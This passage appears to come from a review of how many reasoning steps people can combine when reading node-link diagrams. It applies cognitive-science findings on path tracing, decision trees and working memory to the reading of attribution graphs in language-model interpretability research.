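Only a test that warns readers they will get a single look at the diagram comes close to measuring working memory capacity, because readers then have both a reason and an opportunity to store as much as they can. Cowan excluded tasks with a visible display for much the same reason. Even then, the estimate would apply only to the kind of material tested and the time readers had to study it.

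An experimenter also needs to know what the reader could see at each moment. This is difficult if the whole diagram stays on the screen, because people can see parts of it in their peripheral vision. *Regulating Memory Use*, a study of individual differences in working memory, solves this problem for a copying task. People moved a cursor with the arrow keys, and the model they were copying was visible only while the cursor was inside it. The same arrangement would work for a node-link diagram, with each branch covered until the reader moves to it. But looking would take longer, so people would probably hold more in memory than they do with an ordinary diagram.

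Experiments of this kind with real diagrams are scarce. The closest is *The role of implicit perceptual-motor costs in the integration of information*, in which people chose between two fictitious products described partly in a graph and partly in text. They saw the graph and text side by side, or one at a time, switching with a button press or an eye movement. People rarely switched during their first reading. If readers of node-link diagrams do the same, they should mostly look back later, when they are trying to put the parts together.

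Fox thinks it reasonable to expect that the general processes of graph reading apply to other diagrams too, but the effort of looking back may be quite different. In Peebles and Cheng's experiment, the question was always in the same place and a second look at it took about 0.3 seconds. In an attribution graph with hundreds of nodes, the reader may have to search for the right box again. By analogy with the copying experiments, such readers would probably look back less often and try to remember more, which would make them more likely to lose intermediate results in the most complicated diagrams.

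### What a visible diagram can replace

When a diagram is visible, the reader can look up anything printed on it, including the labels, the connections and the sign of each arrow, instead of remembering it. Ballard and colleagues argue that a small working memory is a handicap only when a person has to do the whole task from memory. Their block-copying task supports this, because copying a block takes only one or two facts at a time, and the person can get them by looking at the model pattern when needed.

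Looking back still requires some memory. *Transsaccadic working memory in healthy ageing and neurodegenerative disease*, which also examined copying, points out that people who look back and forth have less to store but must keep track of where things are after each eye movement. A reader who returns to a crowded diagram needs to remember which branch they were following, or they may pick up the wrong one.

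A visible diagram also can't replace conclusions the reader has drawn but not written down. Looking at "say a capital" again quickly restores the conclusion about that branch, because the label nearly states it. If the branch were a row of twelve arrows, some raising and some lowering the next box, the reader would have to work through the whole row again, so a note would save much more time than a second look.

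Combining several variables in one decision is a separate problem. Du and Sun's students did worse on one four-way interaction than on two three-way ones, even though they could look at every bar as often as they liked. They did not have to remember the bars, though some may have forgotten differences they had worked out.

Boger and Franconeri, following Carpenter and Shah, compare reading a graph to reading a paragraph because the viewer picks out one relation after another. The viewers who missed the shrinking child had the graph in front of them, but looking again doesn't help someone who has no reason to compare the child's two heights.

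How much a visible diagram helps with a complicated junction depends on the question. Suppose box D copies B when A is active and copies C when A is inactive, and this rule is printed beside D. If A and C are active and B isn't, a reader can easily find D's state by looking at A, seeing that only B matters, and then looking at B, which shows that D is inactive. But if the reader isn't told A's state, looking at C or any other box again won't show whether switching C off would change D. The reader has to work out that it would do so only if A is inactive and C was active to begin with.

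## How errors and time grow with the number of steps

Longer paths usually take people more time and lead to more mistakes, but how much an extra step adds depends on the reader's task. In the Dallas diagram, finding a path means searching for a route from "Dallas" to "Austin". Following a path means moving from box to box along a route the reader already knows. Explaining a path is harder to define, but it includes saying why the model answered "Austin" and what would have to change for it to answer "Sacramento". Much of the research on "path tracing" is about finding paths, so it applies less to following and explaining them than the name suggests.

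### Finding a path

Ware, Purchase and colleagues (2002), in *Cognitive measurements of graph aesthetics*, timed people as they looked for the shortest path between two nodes. The networks were small, with 42 nodes and few crossing lines, and people got 93% of the answers right. The number of hops on the shortest path contributed most to their response times, followed by how straight the path was. Those two measures, together with the crossings and branches along the path, accounted for 78.4% of the variation in response time.

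Dawson (2013), in *A Search Set Model of Path Tracing in Graphs*, used a harder version of the task. Twelve students looked for paths of two, three or four hops in 144 networks, each with 75 nodes and 150 links. They had up to 90 seconds per network and held a pen over the nodes they were considering, so Dawson could see where they searched. They found the right path 58.7% of the time. Across the 120 networks in the main analysis, path length correlated with average response time (0.81) and with the number of errors (0.66).

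These are strong correlations, but longer searches are harder because there are more possible routes, which has little to do with how many steps a person can hold in mind. Each node in Dawson's networks had four links on average, so someone starting from a typical node has up to 12 two-hop routes to consider (4 × 3, leaving out the way back) and up to 108 four-hop routes. People don't check them all, because they tend to take the link that points most directly at the target and often give up on a route once it has gone past the target. Dawson's students also kept returning to paths they had already tried, and one admitted to looking at a path "more times than was helpful".

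Crossings and branches often increase with path length, so their effects can be mistaken for effects of length. In Dawson's data, the total number of branches along a path correlated so closely with its length (above 0.90) that Dawson had to leave branches out of the main analysis. A high correlation is expected because each extra hop adds another node, with about four more links to count.

Dawson also counted the crossings on all the routes people were likely to try before finding the right one. When the analysis included these crossings and the path's straightness, length was still the best predictor of response time but no longer contributed significantly to predicting errors. The number of hops could still matter for errors, because a longer path usually gives people more wrong routes to try first, and so more crossings. But the result makes it risky to treat the error rate on a search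 task as the error rate per step of reasoning.

In larger networks, the surroundings of a path matter more than its length. In *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective*, Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues (2020) showed 42 networks of 25 to 175 nodes to 22 people with a background in computer science. Participants had to count the nodes between two highlighted ones on the shortest path. There were one to six nodes in between, so the paths had two to seven hops.

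People were wrong or unsure more than half the time once the networks reached 100 nodes with two links per node, 75 nodes with four, or 50 nodes with six. Networks of these sizes have 200 to 300 links. In the densest networks with 75 or more nodes, accuracy was about 17%, which is what guessing among six answers would give.

The number of nodes and the number of links each accounted for about 70% of the variation in how hard the networks were. Path length was a poor predictor by itself but was useful in combination with the crossings in the whole drawing. One possible reason is that adding links to a network tends to shorten its shortest paths while making them harder to see, so the hardest networks may have had some of the shortest paths. Yoghourdjian and colleagues give a different explanation for why their results disagree with those of Ware and colleagues. They say that people find the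 right path quickly in a small, sparse network, so that path's features determine the difficulty, but that in a crowded network people spend most of their time on other paths.

Performance can even improve as depth increases. *Developing and evaluating quilts for the depiction of large layered graphs* tested path finding with quilts, which show a layered network mainly as a patchwork of grids instead of boxes and lines. As the number of layers rose from 5 to 15, people found paths faster and their accuracy rose from 94% to 98%. If the total number of nodes stayed the same, more layers would have meant fewer nodes in each layer and fewer alternatives at every step. The paths may also not have become much longer, because some links skipped layers.

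The layout of the nodes can also make a path easier or harder to find, even when the number of hops stays the same. Mooney, Miller and colleagues recently tested a measure called stress, which is low when the distances between nodes on the page match the number of hops between them. People did better at finding shortest paths when stress was lower.

### Effort and giving up

Accuracy and time can understate the difficulty of a longer path, because people may keep up their performance by trying harder. Huang, Eades and Hong (2009) make this argument in *Measuring effectiveness of graph visualizations* and combine performance with people's ratings of their own mental effort. In their experiment, effort depended on the drawing, the data and the task, though the networks were fairly small. They had argued in *Predicting Graph Reading Performance* (2006) that an easy-to-read drawing leaves more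 memory for complex thinking. If so, a reader who struggles to find a path will have less memory left for explaining it.

Yoghourdjian and colleagues looked for physical signs of effort by measuring pupil size, heart rate and electrical activity in the brain. They used people's accuracy, response times and ratings to sort the networks into five levels of difficulty. As difficulty increased, pupil size and most of the brain measures rose at first and then fell. The researchers suspect that people stopped trying when a network became too hard, even when they gave an answer instead of choosing "unsure".

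Giving up would also explain why response times didn't rise with the number of nodes in the densest networks. A reader who gives up after a few seconds has a short response time and may also have a small pupil. These measures therefore suggest that a reader found the diagram easy only if the answer was also right.

The measurements leave some doubt about when people gave up. The brain data came from the last five seconds before each answer, chosen because people were more likely to be concentrating then. On a very hard network, those seconds could just as well have come after a long, effortful search that failed. The correlations with difficulty were also tiny (0.09 for pupil size, and between −0.02 and 0.05 for the brain measures), partly because a straight line is a poor fit for measures that rise and then fall.

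More recent work also suggests caution about treating any one measure as the amount of effort. *Discrepancies in Mental Workload Estimation* (2025) estimated workload from the brain activity of people reading charts and solving spatial problems. The estimates didn't match the difficulty of the tasks well and disagreed with people's own ratings. Ratings also have limits. In *Bridging Educational Theories of Cognitive Load to Visualization Design and Evaluation*, most people preferred a visualisation shown in three successive parts to one shown as a single image, but didn't report significantly less mental effort overall.

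### Following a path and explaining it

Decision trees make it easier to separate following from explaining, because the reader never has to search for the path. A decision tree is a node-link diagram that sorts cases into classes using one question at each node. For example, the first question might be whether an animal produces milk. If it does, the tree classifies it as a mammal. If not, the next question is whether it has feathers, and if it does, the tree classifies it as a bird.

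Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, tested 69 students and researchers in computing on animal trees with 3 to 11 end points. People had to take between one and seven steps to reach the end point they needed for an answer. In the simplest task, they followed the tree to classify an animal. In another, they had to say which of the animal's properties would have to change to put it in a different class, which would have to stay the same, and which were irrelevant. For example, for the bird above to become a mammal, milk has to change and feathers are irrelevant. The table shows the results for these two tasks and two others, averaged over all depths.

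| Task | People | Correct | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 69 | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Explain how it could be in another class | 52 | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Check a statement against the tree | 52 | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
| Discover an unusual property of a class | 52 | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

In the classification task, people followed paths almost perfectly, and the number of steps affected their speed but not their accuracy. Piltaver and colleagues compared questions that differed in depth but used trees with the same number of end points and branches per node. The deeper question took significantly longer in 13 of 18 comparisons, and people rated it as significantly harder in 16.

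Accuracy in the other three tasks tended to fall as depth increased, but the differences weren't statistically significant. Depth mattered only if the reader had to read down to the deeper levels. People who compared two whole trees with the same number of end points, one two levels deep and the other four, found them about equally easy to understand.

Explaining took longer and produced more errors than classifying partly because it required more clicks. The explanation task required one click for every level of the tree, while the other tasks required only one. Each extra click took time and was another chance to make a mistake. If an explanation needed four clicks and counted as correct only when all four were right, people who got each click right 97% of the time would get about 88% of explanations right. That is close to the actual figure, and 97% is about how accurate people were on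 a whole classification.

Differences between experts and students suggest that slips with the mouse don't fully explain the gap. Data-mining experts were 99% accurate when classifying and 96% when explaining. Students were nearly as accurate at classifying but fell to 83% when explaining. On the discovery task, which required examining much of the tree, experts scored 89% and students 64%. A novice's ability to follow a path is therefore poor evidence that they can explain it.

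People took longer and made more errors when checking negative statements than positive ones, and this difference was larger than the effect of adding a step. Arrows showing that one box suppresses the next might cause similar difficulty in a diagram of a mechanism, but the study did not include mechanism diagrams.

### Longer explanations and new concepts

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) varied the length of written explanations instead of the depth of a diagram. The explanations were lists of if-then rules, supposedly from a machine-learning system that recommended food or medicine to aliens, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. Each of the six experiments recruited 150 people online. Between 52 and 70 people per experiment passed the practice questions and stayed in the analysis, so the results describe people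 who could already do the task.

Some explanations introduced new concepts, each defined by a combination of conditions. People had to work out whether each concept applied before they could answer, so these concepts are much like intermediate results. The table shows how many extra seconds people who answered correctly took for each addition, estimated by fitting straight lines.

| Addition | Amounts tested | Food | Medicine |
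|---|---|---|---|
| One more rule | 2, 5 or 10 | 1.0 s | 1.2 s |
| One more item in each rule's result | 2 or 5 | 1.6 s | 2.4 s |
| One more new concept | 1, 3 or 5 | 5.9 s | 6.0 s |
| One more repetition of each condition | 2, 3, 4 or 5 | 0.9 s | 1.9 s |

Each new concept added five or six times as much difficulty as each new rule. A reader can scan past a rule that doesn't apply, but has to work out every concept. The effect of concepts was clear in both settings, while the effect of rules passed the researchers' strict statistical test in only one, and the effect of repetition passed it in neither.

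People were also 8 to 13 seconds slower when a concept had a name and a separate definition than when the rules stated its conditions each time. Lage and colleagues suggest that separate definitions may have made the explanation harder to scan. It is also possible that a name works as a chunk only after a person has learned it, and these names were new in every question.

None of these additions significantly affected accuracy. The researchers think this is because they told people to put accuracy before speed, so people took longer instead of making mistakes.

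Errors and time also depended on the kind of question. For some questions, people predicted the system's recommendation, which mainly requires following the rules. For others, they read about a change in the alien's situation and judged whether a given recommendation would go from right to wrong or the reverse. The questions about changes took 9 to 21 seconds longer, depending on the experiment, and people got fewer of them right, even though a guess had an even chance of being correct. Part of the extra time came from applying the rules twice, once before the change and once after it. But anyone who uses an explanation to work out what would have happened otherwise has to spend that time too.

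### Is there a break at four steps?

These experiments fit a gradual rise in errors and time with each step better than a sharp break after four steps, but few of them could have detected a break. Dawson never tested paths longer than four hops. The 90-second time limit would also have hidden a steep rise in the hardest cases, since people already averaged 85 seconds on the slowest network. Yoghourdjian and colleagues used paths of up to seven hops, but they didn't vary path length separately from the size and density of the network.

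The decision trees provide better evidence. If following a path suddenly became difficult after four steps, classification accuracy should have dropped in the deeper trees, and it didn't. A single break can't explain the extra time either, because depth slowed people down in most of the comparisons. These findings apply to following a visible path with one simple question at each node. The limit of about four interacting variables gives no reason to expect a break there, since the reader considers only one property at a time. The data on explaining are too sparse to show whether it becomes suddenly harder after four steps, with only 18 questions spread over different depths and kinds of tree.

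The experiments with new concepts went above four concepts, to five, but tested nothing between three and five. A straight line fitted to the response times would hide a bend. A collapse in accuracy at five concepts would have pulled the fitted accuracy line down, but that line was almost flat. Accuracy therefore probably didn't collapse, at least for people with unlimited time and every definition in view.

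A steady risk of error at each step makes long paths unreliable. If a reader gets each hop right 95% of the time and never notices a mistake, they will follow two hops correctly 90% of the time, four hops 81% and eight hops 66%. Accuracy falls by about four percentage points between four hops and five, much as it does between other neighbouring lengths. An experiment would have to find a clearly larger drop there to show a break after four hops, like the abrupt failures in Hegarty's computer model when its memory filled up.

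Such an experiment would need paths of every length from one hop to about eight, with the same number of branches and crossings at each hop. Each path would have to be highlighted so that readers didn't have to search for it. Half the readers could say where the path leads, and the other half could say what would happen at its end if one box in the middle were switched off. If accuracy fell faster with length in the second group, the difficulty added by each step would depend on whether readers had to explain the path or only follow it.

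## How many steps of a neural mechanism a reader can combine

The paths in the experiments had definite lengths, but the number of steps between a word and the model's answer in an attribution graph depends partly on how researchers built the graph and how much of it they removed to make it readable.

### Building an attribution graph

A language model processes a sentence in layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between words, and neurons then work on the information at each word. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to label. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for the neurons, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce their outputs while using only a few of its own units, called features, at a time. Their largest substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at each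 word or piece of a word.

The substitute isn't exact. The best substitute for a smaller, 18-layer research model chose the same next word as the original on about half of the test prompts. To study one sentence, the researchers add the remaining differences back as "error nodes" so that the final output matches exactly. Arrows lead out of these nodes but not into them, and nobody can say what the nodes represent. The researchers also keep the attention heads' behavior fixed as it was for that sentence.

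With attention fixed, the strength of an arrow is the activity of the feature at its start multiplied by a weight that is constant for a given sentence. If a "Dallas" feature has an activity of 2 and its weight to a "Texas" feature is 1.5, the arrow has a strength of 3. A feature's input is the sum of the strengths of all the arrows into it, and the feature is active only if this sum exceeds a threshold.

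### From millions of arrows to a few boxes

Even a short sentence can produce a graph with millions of arrows, so the researchers remove the parts that matter least to the answer. They ignore the signs of the arrows and rescale the strengths so that those entering each node add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its arrows' strengths, so a path with arrows of 0.5 and 0.4 has a strength of 0.2. A node's influence is the total strength of all the paths from it to the answer. If A is the matrix of rescaled strengths, these totals come from A + A² + A³ + …, where A² covers the paths with two arrows, A³ those with three, and so on. The researchers keep enough of the most influential nodes to account for about 80% of the influence, and then prune the arrows in a similar way.

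Pruning typically leaves about one node in 10 and one arrow in 500. The table shows the results when Ameisen and colleagues pruned one graph by different amounts. The graph is for a sentence in which the model completes an acronym. Completeness is the share of the input to the important nodes that comes from parts still in the graph.

| Influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
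| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (the usual setting) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A graph with 27 nodes would be far easier to read than one with 236, but it leaves out much more of the computation. Many graphs are larger than this one, with tens of thousands of arrows left after pruning.

The researchers then choose the nodes that seem most important and group them by hand into supernodes. Depending on what they want to show, they may group features that respond to similar text, promote similar outputs or have similar arrows. A graph looks like the Dallas diagram only after this step. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person can often spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes, but usually needs one to two hours to understand the graph as a whole.

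The number of hops also depends on the method used to make the graph. Ameisen and colleagues compared two graphs of the same computation, in which a model processed an analogy about capital cities. Paths from the words to the answer averaged 2.3 links in the graph made with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 in the graph made with per-layer transcoders, which have separate features for every layer.

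Much of the difference comes from repetition. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph has a path of seven links on which every node is a Copenhagen feature. The cross-layer graph replaces all these nodes with features in the first layer. Because the path repeats one concept, a reader hardly has to combine seven ideas to follow it. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features then strengthen each other over several layers. If the model really does this, the cross-layer graph doesn't show it.

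### The Dallas graph in full

In the published Dallas diagram, the branches through "Texas" and "say a capital" meet at "say Austin", a group of features that push the model towards the word "Austin". This group raises the output, and "Texas" and "say a capital" also have arrows straight to the output. "Dallas" has a direct arrow to "say Austin", the shortcut that skips "Texas".

A reader can therefore get from "Dallas" to the output by three routes and from "capital" by two, each with two or three hops. The table goes through the diagram in one convenient order. The counts come from applying Halford and colleagues' rules to the diagram, and nobody has tested these counts on readers.

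| What the reader works out | Interacting variables | Arity | Earlier results in use | Results stored for later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "capital" leads to "say a capital" | request, kind of answer | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "Dallas" leads to "Texas" | city, state | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| "Texas" and "say a capital" lead to "say Austin" | state, kind of answer, answer | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| The same, with the shortcut from "Dallas" | city, state, kind of answer, answer | up to 4 | 2 | 0 |
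| Three groups together raise the output | state, kind of answer, "say Austin", output | up to 4 | 3 | 0 |

The longest route has three hops, the reader needs at most three earlier results at once, and no step involves more than four variables. Lindsey and colleagues chose this as their introductory example, and it already reaches the proposed limit if the reader includes the shortcut.

The shortcut doesn't always make the step harder. In ordinary sentences the city determines the state, so a reader can split the four variables into two relations, one between city and state and another among state, kind of answer and answer. Recombining these relations produces no false combinations, so the effective complexity is three. The reader has to relate all four variables at once only if someone varies the city and state independently.

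Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features while the model was processing the sentence about Dallas, and activated the "California" features they had found with a sentence about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". To predict this from the diagram, a reader has to weigh the Dallas features, which still promote "Austin", against the California features, which promote "Sacramento", while remembering that the sentence asks for a capital. The diagram suggests that the route through the state is important, but the labels alone don't show that its effect will outweigh the city's. The result also depends on how strongly the researchers activated the new features. When they swapped in features for places that aren't US states, they sometimes had to activate them more strongly to change the answer.

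The results of simpler tests also matched the diagram. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model then named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model continue with something that wasn't a capital. A reader needs only one or two of the arrows to predict each result.

### Influences that add up

The table gives the highest arity a step could have. A reader may need to relate fewer variables at once, because the influences arriving at a feature are added together. Even with ten arrows, a reader can keep a running total, and each addition involves only three variables (the old total, the next arrow's influence and the new total).

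This works for the question "how much input did this feature receive?" For other questions, the reader has to consider interactions again because of the threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "say Austin" receives 4 from "Texas", 3 from "say a capital" and 1 from "Dallas", and that its activity equals its total input if that total is above 5.5 and is zero otherwise. Removing the direct arrow from "Dallas" lowers its activity from 8 to 7, a loss of 1. If the input from "Texas" were only half as strong, removing the same arrow would lower the total from 6 to 5 and switch the feature off, a loss of 6. The effect of the "Dallas" arrow depends on the strength of the "Texas" arrow, so the two interact.

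In this example, neither "Texas" nor "say a capital" is enough without the other, and a reader who keeps only a running total could easily miss that. Removing the "Dallas" features is harder to think through than removing one arrow, because the reader has to subtract the direct contribution, work out how far "Texas" falls without "Dallas", subtract that too, and then compare the total with the threshold.

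The threshold also limits how complicated a single feature can be. Ameisen and colleagues show that no feature computed in one step from two separate numbers can detect exactly the pairs that add up to 5. A feature active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The four numbers contribute the same total however they are paired, so if both right pairs exceed the threshold, at least one wrong pair must too. The model avoids this limit by using intermediate features that respond to particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

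The same argument shows that a single feature can't implement the junction in which A decides whether D copies B or C. D should be active when only A and B are on and when only C is on, but inactive when only A and C are on and when only B is on. Both pairs of cases contain A, B and C once each, so they have the same total input, and a single feature can't be active in both cases of one pair and neither case of the other. With attention fixed, the model needs at least one more feature to follow this rule, so a reader who looks at individual features will find the rule already partly segmented into simpler steps. If researchers group those features into one supernode, however, the reader has to interpret the whole junction in one step again.

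Predicting the effect of removing a feature can be difficult even in a well-understood graph. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one route computes the last digit, 5, and another computes that the answer is near 92, which together give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which fits the idea that it was now adding 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2. The model answered 91, so this sensible explanation would have given a reader one right prediction and one wrong one.

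### What a supernode hides

Supernodes are conceptual chunks. A reader who accepts them can think about six boxes instead of dozens of features, but loses sight of the features inside each box, just as a dial showing velocity doesn't show the distance and time it is calculated from.

Drawing a supernode as a single box hides details such as how many features it contains. In the acronym graph for "National Digital Analytics Group", the supernode that promotes words starting with D has six features and the one that promotes A as the second letter has only one, but their boxes look alike. Suppressing the one-feature supernode at the usual strength hardly changed the answer, and the researchers had to suppress it five times as strongly to see an effect.

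Features grouped together for one sentence may also have little in common in other contexts. Ameisen and colleagues' "Michael Jordan" supernode includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. One of the "Texas" features in the Dallas graph responds to text about law and government in Texas. This focus makes no difference to naming the capital, but it might matter a good deal in a sentence about courts.

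The model probably doesn't have a single feature for saying each word, although labels such as "say Austin" suggest that it does. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them. So a reader who learns "say during" as one item from a single graph can't assume that the next graph will contain the same features.

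Some features have effects that their labels don't suggest. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that becomes active when "Austin" is the likely next word and makes the model less likely to say it. They suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence. Everything in the simplified diagram pushes towards "Austin", so a reader has no reason to think this feature exists.

Supernodes can still be useful. Ameisen and colleagues try to group features whose effects on later nodes have the same sign, so a reader who treats the group as one unit will usually get the direction of its effect right. Treating it as one unit is safe when the answer to the reader's question is the same for every feature in the group. A reader who asks what would happen if half the "Texas" features were missing has to look at the features individually.

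### Grouping by machine

Grouping by hand takes too long for large numbers of graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for making graphs of publicly available models, with a viewer on the website Neuronpedia. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues (2025) report in a review that people had already made more than 7,000 graphs there. Understanding them all, at one to two hours each, would take 7,000 to 14,000 hours.

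*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses a language model, GPT-5 mini, to describe and group the features in a graph. The model first describes each feature, using the words the feature promotes and examples of text that activate it. It then sorts the descriptions of the 50 most influential features into named groups, adds the rest in batches, merges similar groups and drops irrelevant ones. Annotating a graph costs about 5 to 60 cents, depending on its size.

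They tested the method on 100 questions like the Dallas one, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. The pipeline produced a supernode for the intermediate step in 97 of them. In two others it missed features for that step that were present, and in the last one the pruned graph had no such features. Suppressing the supernodes it found made the right answer less likely and amplifying them made it more likely, so the supernodes affected the answer and didn't just have plausible names.

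Patel and colleagues also compared their automatic groups with groups that people had made for 15 graphs. A language model read the description of a group and chose which one of ten features belonged to it. It was right 67% of the time with the human groups and 81% with automatic groups of about the same size. In a second test, it had to pick out the texts that activate a group, and it scored 82% with both kinds.

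When the pipeline processed more features, it put more of them in each box but barely increased the number of boxes the reader sees. With the 50 most influential features, it made about seven groups of four. With the whole graph, it made about eight groups of 26. Patel and colleagues say the labels were too coarse for arithmetic, where they missed the structure that researchers already knew about.

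In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) group features by how they respond to several related sentences. For the Dallas graph, these include "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas" and "The capital city of Texas is Austin". One feature at first looked like a detector for the word "is". In the other sentences it was most active on various small words just before "capital", so the method labelled it "Say (capital)". Fixed rules then sort the features into four roles and group those with the same role and name.

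In Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, the Dallas graph had 1,182 features. The table compares the automatic grouping with one that people made for the same sentence.

| | Grouped by people | Grouped automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the groups | 21 | 458 |
| Supernodes | 5 | 8 |
| Completeness | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Influence from words to answer that passes through the groups | 30% | 53% |
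| Successful swaps, out of 49 | 38 | 40 |

In each swap, Birardi and Paulo started with a sentence about one of the other 49 states, suppressed the features for that state and amplified those for the Dallas sentence. A swap succeeded if the model then answered "Austin". Swapping the same number of random features from the same layers never succeeded, and swapping the most influential features, chosen without regard to their labels, succeeded at most 6 times. The labels therefore carry real information about what the features do. But people had grouped only the Dallas graph, so the result for the human grouping depends partly on automatic grouping.

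The small human grouping worked almost as well as the automatic one, which has more than 20 times as many features. A successful swap therefore shows that a group contains enough of the right features to change the answer, but the group may not contain all of them. The fourth row matters more to readers because it shows that someone who understood the five boxes perfectly would be following 30% of the influence from the sentence to the answer.

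The method did less well on some other subjects. Birardi and Paulo tried every pair of states, and 73% of the swaps succeeded. The success rate was 78% for book authors, 42% for company founders and 19% for painters' first names. These rates are also generous, because Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of groups and searched for a suitable strength when a swap failed.

### Labels and whole chains

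Most of these tests cover one group at a time. The clearest example is *ADAG*, another automatic system, which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested on Llama 3.1 8B. They gave a language model a group's label and asked it to predict which words in a sentence would activate the group and which answers the group would make more likely. They then measured how well the predictions correlated with the truth, with 1 as a perfect score. For eight groups from the capitals task, human-written and machine-written labels scored about the same on average for the activating words (0.78 and 0.77), but the machine-written labels scored higher for the answers (0.81 against 0.65).

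Good scores on such a test don't show that anyone understands the whole chain. A person could know what all eight labels mean and still not know that "Texas" and "say a capital" have to work together. Patel and colleagues' pipeline doesn't use the arrows between features when it forms its groups. All three projects scored the labels with a language model or by the effect on the model under study, so no human reader took part.

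Swapping the city, the state and the capital together was the best way to change the answer for only about 15% of all pairs of states. For the rest, changing one or two of them worked better. A reader of the Dallas diagram might reasonably expect the three-way swap to work best, which suggests how poorly labels can predict the effect of a swap.

Tests of how many steps people can combine seem to be rare. The closest is in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026), which describes a website that displays three kinds of analysis of a language model, including a graph of its features. Eighteen computer science undergraduates used the website for about an hour and answered three multiple-choice questions about each kind of analysis. Average scores were 95% for those with little experience of language models, 98% for those with some, and 100%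 for the most experienced.

These scores are too high to show what the students found difficult, and they combine the graph with the two other analyses. An AI-written explanation also appeared beside every graph, so students could have answered from the text. In interviews, students said they were often overwhelmed by displays that showed too much information at once, and Eidt and Feldhus give the main graph as an example. Students much preferred a tool for exploring small parts of the graph. The research on piecemeal reading would predict this, but the study didn't vary the number of steps or the number of interacting inputs, so it can't show how many of either students can handle before they stop understanding the graph.

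A fairer test of understanding would use questions that readers can't answer from a single label. For the Dallas graph, readers could predict the model's output after researchers suppress "say a capital", after they swap "Texas" for "California", and after they do both. The researchers would get the correct answers by making the same changes to the model. If readers did well on the single changes but badly on the combined one, their difficulty would be in combining the steps rather than reading the labels.

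Even a reader who passed would have understood the graph, but not necessarily the model. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph shows that the model answered "B" because of features that respond to text after "(B)", but not how it picked out 1945, because that depended on the attention heads, which the method holds fixed. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each graph also covers only one sentence. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath's review calls the graphs "execution traces", since a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

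### Longer chains inside models

The Dallas chain has only two steps, and Lindsey and colleagues leave open how many steps a model can take before it produces a word, and whether larger models can take more. There may be a limit, because a model goes through its layers once for each word. Earlier research that they cite found that models can fail a two-step question because they reach the second step in layers too late to carry it out. Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from October 2024, so its two-step chain is a poor guide to what current models do.

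Even a reader who makes no mistakes may predict the model's behaviour less well when combining many arrows than when combining two. Ameisen and colleagues changed the activity of features in the model and in their substitute for it, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects were still quite similar (about 0.8 on a scale where 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction), but they differed more with every further layer. An experiment on long neural chains would therefore need to separate readers' mistakes from errors in the graph.

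### An estimate for readers

No experiment has measured how many steps of a neural mechanism a reader can combine, so the estimates below are inferences from studies of pulleys, decision trees, bar graphs and Latin squares. The estimates assume that the reader can see the graph, knows what the labels mean and has a clear question to answer.

There is probably no fixed limit on how many steps a reader can combine in a chain where each box only raises or lowers the next. The reader needs only the latest result, and people followed decision trees for up to seven steps without a clear loss of accuracy. Still, a reader who gets each step right 98% of the time would be right about 85% of the time after eight steps. There is probably also no fixed limit on how many arrows into one box a reader can combine, as long as their effects add up and the question is about the total. Notes should help in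 both cases.

When the inputs to a box interact, most readers should be able to combine two, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Errors should become noticeable with three inputs and common with four. In the bar-graph experiments, Du and Sun's students were right 84% of the time with three interacting causes and 72% with four, and Halford and colleagues' academics were guessing with five. Readers could do much better if they find a good way to split up the interaction, or much worse if they don't realise that the inputs interact.

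Combining these figures gives a very rough estimate of how much a junction matters. If one hop in the eight-hop chain is a junction that readers get right 72% of the time, the chance of getting the whole chain right falls from 85% to about 63%. Adding 15 easy hops to the original chain would have about the same effect. The 98% per easy hop is an assumption and the 72% comes from a different task, so the exact figure of 15 means little, but a single junction could easily matter more than the length of the chain.

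Experts should be able to combine more steps. Familiarity with labels such as "say a capital" leaves them more room in memory for everything else, but it doesn't reduce the number of boxes that interact at a junction. To reduce that number, an expert must have learned the junction itself as a chunk, for example by recognising "Texas" and "say a capital" leading to "say Austin" as an ordinary case of looking up a state's capital. The whole Dallas graph then becomes two easy steps, and several such patterns could fit into one explanation of a much larger graph.

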